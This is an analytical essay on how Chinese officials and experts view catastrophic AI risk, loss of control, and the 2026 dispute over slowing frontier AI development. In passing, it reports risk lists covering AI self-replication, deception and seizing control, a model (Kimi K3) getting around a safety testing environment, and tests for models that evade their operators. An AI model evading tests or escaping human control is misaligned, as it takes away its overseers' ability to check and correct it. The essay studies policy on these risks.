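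Singer and colleagues conclude that the association's main job was to represent China abroad, and that the government probably backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions. Fu said the association had government support, but it was unclear which ministry provided it. By Sheehan's test the result is mixed, because the association's leaders feared catastrophe but the state had given them no power over Chinese companies.

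They may still have had some influence. In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, and Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks and of systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk noted that this language was more specific than the plenum clause and resembled the documents from Paris. Similar wording is modest evidence of influence, but the session came only about two months after those documents, and the shared ideas are more distinctive than "human control". However, the session covered much more than frontier models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* notes that the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a computer vision expert who had rarely discussed large models in public.

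### Two versions of a framework

Chinese technical advisers were also writing about loss of control. In September 2024, TC260, the cybersecurity and AI standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, issued the first AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks and responses. As translated in Colville's *Responding to AI Risks* (China Media Project, 2024), the framework did not rule out that AI could acquire resources, reproduce itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Colville noted that this came at the very end of a long list. The more immediate risks included leaks of state secrets, foreign interference with the AI supply chain, and challenges to the "traditional social order".

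*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares the first version with the second, which followed a year later. The second version adds an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, which puts loss of control first and says that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. It also proposes countermeasures such as circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A passage on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons uses the phrase "loss of control" for a form of misuse, in which terrorists gain weapons knowledge through AI, and suggests keeping sensitive material out of training data. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explanatory article that the revision had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

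Sheehan and Singer considered whether TC260 wrote the framework for foreigners. Both versions have official English translations, and the stated purpose of the first was to promote consensus among governments. But the committee released the second during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first had already led to Chinese technical standards. Ten days after releasing the second, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the main audience was domestic, which makes the framework better evidence of what Chinese experts and advisers think. It is evidence only of their views, and nobody outside the party knows how its leaders rank the nearly thirty risks in the catalogue. Sheehan and Singer judged that China still gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric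 and practice".

### Colville's objection

Colville thinks analysts like Sheehan wrongly take shared vocabulary as evidence of shared concern. In his July 2025 article for China Media Project, he names Sheehan, Singer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Singer had seen in the 17 Chinese companies' pledge on AI *anquan* a surprising agreement between developers in the two countries on safeguards against catastrophe.

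In response, Colville looks at the generative AI standards of March 2025, which many of the same companies helped to write. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every language and type of content the service offers, and update it at least once a month. Some of the 31 listed risks would be familiar in other countries, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include "undermining national unity and social stability". A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible extremism. The pledge was voluntary, but a company can't legally launch a chatbot in China until the Cyberspace Administration has accepted it.

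He then asked three models, one each from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, writing in English. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some but also promoted government initiatives. When asked about Taiwan's democratization, Zhipu's model denied that any such process existed. Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments.

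Colville argues that part of what China calls safety makes the world less safe, because AI that helps an authoritarian state shape public opinion is one of the catastrophic risks that Western safety researchers have described.

The objection seriously weakens the companies' pledge as evidence of agreement. The signatories knew that censorship standards were coming, and "safety and security" could easily have meant the same thing in the pledge as in the standards. The chatbot trials prove less, because they confirm only that Chinese models follow the party line, which Sheehan doesn't dispute. A model's answer about Taiwan isn't evidence about whether its developers or regulators fear losing control of AI.

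### Censorship and fear of catastrophe

The two concerns appear together in TC260's work. In February 2024 the committee published a technical document on testing generative AI, which it then began turning into a national standard. The document dealt mainly with political content, discrimination and commercial violations, but Concordia AI found that it also mentioned long-term risks such as deception and self-replication.

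Sheehan thinks content control has driven China's binding AI rules and will continue to do so, while attention to catastrophic risk has grown alongside it. He told Colville in 2024 that deepfakes were a compliance matter for the internet regulator and fell outside the newer idea of AI safety. Sheehan and Singer also suggest that the government's desire to control information might add to its concern about catastrophic risk, because an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control.

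Concerns about content and about dangerous abilities compete for regulators' and companies' time, and so far content has had most of it. Chinese regulators approved 238 generative AI services in 2024 under a process that tests mainly for content and gives officials access to a model before release. They could use the same process to test for dangerous abilities, and Sheehan suggested in 2024 that evaluations by Chinese safety laboratories might become part of regulation. In January 2025 TC260 included loss of control in a draft list of standards it might develop. In October, the standards that Sheehan and Singer could cite as already in force were about labelling AI-generated content.

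## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

Before 2026, Chinese officials could voice concern about AI safety without having to give up much. Then the heads of the leading American AI companies called for pacing, which means slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up, and people in China had to say what they thought of it. Their answers are the hardest test so far of the claim that concern about catastrophic risk has reached the Chinese government.

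### Agents, a speech and a third framework

For most of the year, the evidence increasingly supported Sheehan's view. In May the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, developers must under the guidelines get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions.

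The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. Given that context, the phrase probably covers ordinary accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, at least as much as a system escaping its developers' control. But developers would need many of the same tools for both, and the guidelines, unlike the earlier frameworks, are instructions to companies.

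On 17 July Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* treats as a further sign of the government's focus on AI. Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". His 2023 governance initiative used almost the same words, so the speech shows that the principle had lasted but not that his concern had grown. The official summary of his four points, in the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), lists openness and innovation first and risk second. Xi also had diplomatic reasons to talk about governance. The day before, representatives of 29 countries had signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, the Shanghai body that Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier.

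Li has been blunter than Xi. At a "Summer Davos" meeting, he spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and warned of serious consequences if governance did not keep up, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*.

In September TC260, a Chinese standards committee, issued a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which also covers AI that improves itself. Many researchers expect AI to escape human control through self-improvement, so its inclusion in an official list of risks matters. The framework is still non-binding. Reuters concluded from the two earlier versions, the agent guidelines and Xi's speech that the Chinese authorities consider an escape from human oversight "serious enough to plan for".

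### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed slowing AI development and warned about China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly backed him. Amodei wrote that America's room to slow down "will be limited by the lead that U.S ...", above all the Chinese Communist Party. To protect that lead, he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers.

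Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". The "script" in the title comes from the *Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper, which wrote that the essay looked like a voice of reason but concealed provisions for containing China. Xiang Ligang, one of the commentators it interviewed, pointed to a real tension in the plan, which is that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation but also wants restrictions that make China less likely to cooperate.

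The best-known reply came from the foreign ministry and is usually quoted as the single word "fearmongering". Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, at more length as saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, and that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI". He doesn't mention pacing in these remarks, let alone refuse it. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, treated the reply as a dismissal of the slowdown. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) treated it as an answer to the demand for curbs on China, which fits Guo's words better. Still, if the government were eager to slow down, Guo could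 easily have said so here, and he didn't.

Later articles in the state press questioned the Americans' motives. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) noted that the companies asking for a slowdown were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares, and concluded that they wanted to protect their market position. It also granted that AI raised "legitimate safety concerns" that needed global discussion. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cited Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate shared the aim of containing China.

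### Scepticism or rejection

Many observers took these replies to mean that China had refused any cooperation on safety. Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) disagreed in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, published in November. They drew on the official statements, editorials in the *Global Times* and *China Daily*, coverage in China's technology and business press, and conversations with people who work on AI policy in China.

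They argue that Beijing was answering Amodei's attack on the Party and barely addressed his proposal. When someone offers both at once, they write, the party "will invariably focus on the attack, not the proposal". The summer's events give this some support. In June and July, Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies all said publicly that safety might require a deliberate slowdown. Mainstream Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but the government commented only when a call for pacing came with a call for tighter chip controls. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay also attracted far more attention than the earlier statements, and official silence in July may have been indifference.

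After discussing officials, Sheehan and Zhuang describe the wider community of technologists and policy people as sceptical. Some doubt Amodei's motives, and others doubt that a slowdown is feasible. Much of the press coverage simply reported what American executives had said and which camps they belonged to. Sheehan and Zhuang compare this mood to the American one and say the Chinese community is "in no way embracing pacing". Their distinction between scepticism and rejection matters because better terms or new evidence might persuade a sceptic, but someone who sees pacing as an American weapon would first have to stop distrusting America.

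Their boldest claim, which rests on the conversations, is that some influential members of China's AI policy community have expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one possible response. These people may speak more freely in private than in a newspaper, especially after the state press has called an idea a Cold War script. But the advisers are unnamed, so nobody else can check how influential they are. People who agree to talk to an American think tank are probably more open to cooperation than their colleagues, and may adjust what they say to suit a foreign guest. Interest in a policy is also well short of support for it. The conversations make it likely that some advisers are privately considering a slowdown, but don't show that this view is common or that anyone in the leadership shares it.

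Some named people have said similar things in public. *Superintelligence development* (Jin, 2026) presents an interview in which Yi Zeng told a *People's Daily* commentator why safety should be the top priority. The state-run *China Daily* published it under the headline "Better slow than sorry". Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026) reports that in late September HongJiang Zhang, now at a venture capital firm, said people should put more effort into testing models than into expanding what they can do. His position is close to pacing, and he stated it two weeks after the foreign ministry's reply. But Zeng and Zhang both signed the first IDAIS statement in 2023, so their remarks don't show that concern has spread to new people.

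Stronger evidence that the concern was spreading came in mid-November, when *Qiushi*, the party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" is looser than the English one, and some readers take it to mean only a burst of intelligence. The article may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down. Still, a party journal was now making an argument that Gao Wen and his co-authors had made in a 2021 research paper.

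### "Development is paramount"

By December Gao, who still advises the government on AI, was himself arguing against a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong early that month he said, "Development is paramount." *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays the *South China Morning Post*'s report of the discussion. The forum followed new essays by Amodei and Altman. Amodei now wanted laws that included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help.

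Gao's remarks are harder for Sheehan and Zhuang to explain than the foreign ministry's. He was responding to the proposal itself, not defending the party against an insult, and he thought regulators should not hold back progress because of any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, questioned the Americans' motives, saying that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. But he also made a policy argument, pointing out that strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation in civil aviation, and he wanted companies to be required to report incidents.

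Gao would still restrict systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals, which is close to the dangers described in the 2021 paper. He had described AGI as distant in 2024, so he may never have been as alarmed as that paper suggests. His disagreement with Amodei is partly about which systems to restrict, since a system that designs its own successor could well fall under Gao's restrictions.

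Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one of them will cross the limits they have set. If he is right, Gao's targeted limits, which would apply only to dangerous systems, could take effect too late, and a general slowdown would have an advantage over them.

### Behind in the race, or afraid of something else

Eric Xu of Huawei explained the lack of alarm in September by saying that Chinese laboratories can't yet perceive the risks that American ones report. He concluded that they should speed up. In *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026), a researcher at Oxford agrees with Xu's premise. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most outsiders believe, but see themselves as fast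 followers. He says they expect American laboratories to do the hard work on alignment and security, and plan to copy the results.

This reading fits the companies' behaviour. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap on self-improving AI in June, and according to jacquesthibs, Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The reading also implies that the calm is temporary. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese developers may soon have their own worrying incidents. If Xu is right that people fear only what they can see in their own models, chip controls that keep China further behind would also delay the concern that Amodei will eventually need from it.

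Other writers think Beijing is more afraid of people than of machines. Catherine Thorbecke argued in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the government's more immediate fear is AI helping humans to "tear society apart". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay the day after Amodei's. He listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime, and said that advanced American models threatened China's critical infrastructure. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026), Puel similarly considers China's AI race inseparable from the need to preserve party control. Colville had made a related objection to Sheehan a year earlier, citing content rules.

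The evidence for this reading is good, because it comes from a minister writing for a domestic audience in the same week as the dispute. But a state can fear both misuse and runaway systems, and the two fears lead to different policies. A state that fears hackers and agitators has reason to cooperate against cyberattacks, but also to build stronger models for its own defence.

Officials may also trust their own power to deal with a rogue system. Lily Kuo suggests in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that Beijing could simply shut the system down, black out the internet and round up those responsible. That would work only if the system stayed within the state's reach, but TC260's own frameworks cover the possibility of AI copying itself and acquiring outside resources.

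Sheehan accepts part of the argument that China is not preoccupied with runaway AI. He told Thompson that Americans fit every new development into a story about approaching AGI, while Xi sees AI as a tool for improving a huge number of industries. In his account, China's leaders look at each piece of evidence without assuming that AGI is approaching. Warnings about superintelligence therefore face more skepticism in Beijing than in San Francisco.

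### Safety in parallel

Sheehan had already proposed a policy for two governments that worry about AI but won't slow down together. In July, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) called it "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep developing AI while reducing its risks for its own security, whatever the other did. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Contact between the two would help make both countries' systems safer and let each see what the other was doing.

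Experts from both countries would compare ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operators. Such exchanges are risky, because knowing how to test for an ability can help someone build it. Sheehan would want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If technical talks proved too risky, the two sides could discuss their general approaches to testing. He thinks Americans could also learn from China's system of registering and testing models, though not from its controls on speech.

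The plan doesn't require the Americans to believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously". Sheehan argues that a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. The Americans would gain confidence in their counterparts' understanding but not their intentions, and Sheehan admits that this doesn't guarantee action.

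Sheehan also thinks American negotiators should refuse if China offers to do more on safety in exchange for looser US export controls on chips. In his view, safety is a changing technical problem that takes sustained effort, and a government that works on it only as a concession will do it badly. His plan therefore depends on sincere concern, though not on trust. It requires much less concern than pacing does, because a country can run better tests without giving up its place in the race, whereas a company that pauses has to know whether its rivals have paused too. Sheehan acknowledges that such modest measures may not be enough.

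### Ding's quarrel with Anthropic

Ding also argued against Anthropic in 2026, but for other reasons. His ChinAI essay predates the pacing dispute. It responds to a 14 May paper in which Anthropic described two possible worlds in 2028, one with a commanding American lead and one with "authoritarian AI leadership", and recommended tighter chip controls to secure the first.

Ding doubts that transformative AI is two years away, and he also doubts that it would change the balance of power quickly once it arrived. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that their effects took decades to spread through economies and armies. Electricity changed armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics, not through spectacular weapons. He thinks China is especially slow to spread new technologies, and notes that its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American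 rate. If AI's effects on national power are ten years away or more, the drawbacks of chip controls matter more, because China has time to build its own chip industry.

In a footnote on safety, he says he isn't convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors raises the danger at low levels of capability but can lower it at higher ones. He also argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety, especially if governments come to rely on chips that can verify how people use them. He accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile, but wants their supporters to acknowledge the harm to cooperation.

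Sheehan wants to keep chips out of the safety talks, while Ding doubts that the two can be kept apart. The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay four months later supports Ding, since officials answered the chip demands and ignored the safety argument. His doubts about timing look weaker now. One reader objected at the time that he hardly considered that AI might speed up its own development, and by December the panel in Hong Kong agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. His argument about slow diffusion could still hold even if the technology advances fast, but it is an argument against haste and doesn't show whether anyone in Beijing is afraid.

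### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments kept talking throughout the dispute. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, they agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. These efforts had produced no obvious result by early December. Kanchwala describes their status as unclear, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng apparently held no follow-up meeting on the subject at the November summit in Shenzhen.

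Trump and Xi did discuss AI there. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails", without saying what these were, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), quotes its statement that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase Xi had used in July. Neither side has announced any agreement to slow AI development.

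The incident mechanism is the most concrete of these promises, and the Chinese experts in Hong Kong wanted to use it. Gong Ke proposed that the two governments first agree on what counts as an AI accident and then decide which ones they must report.
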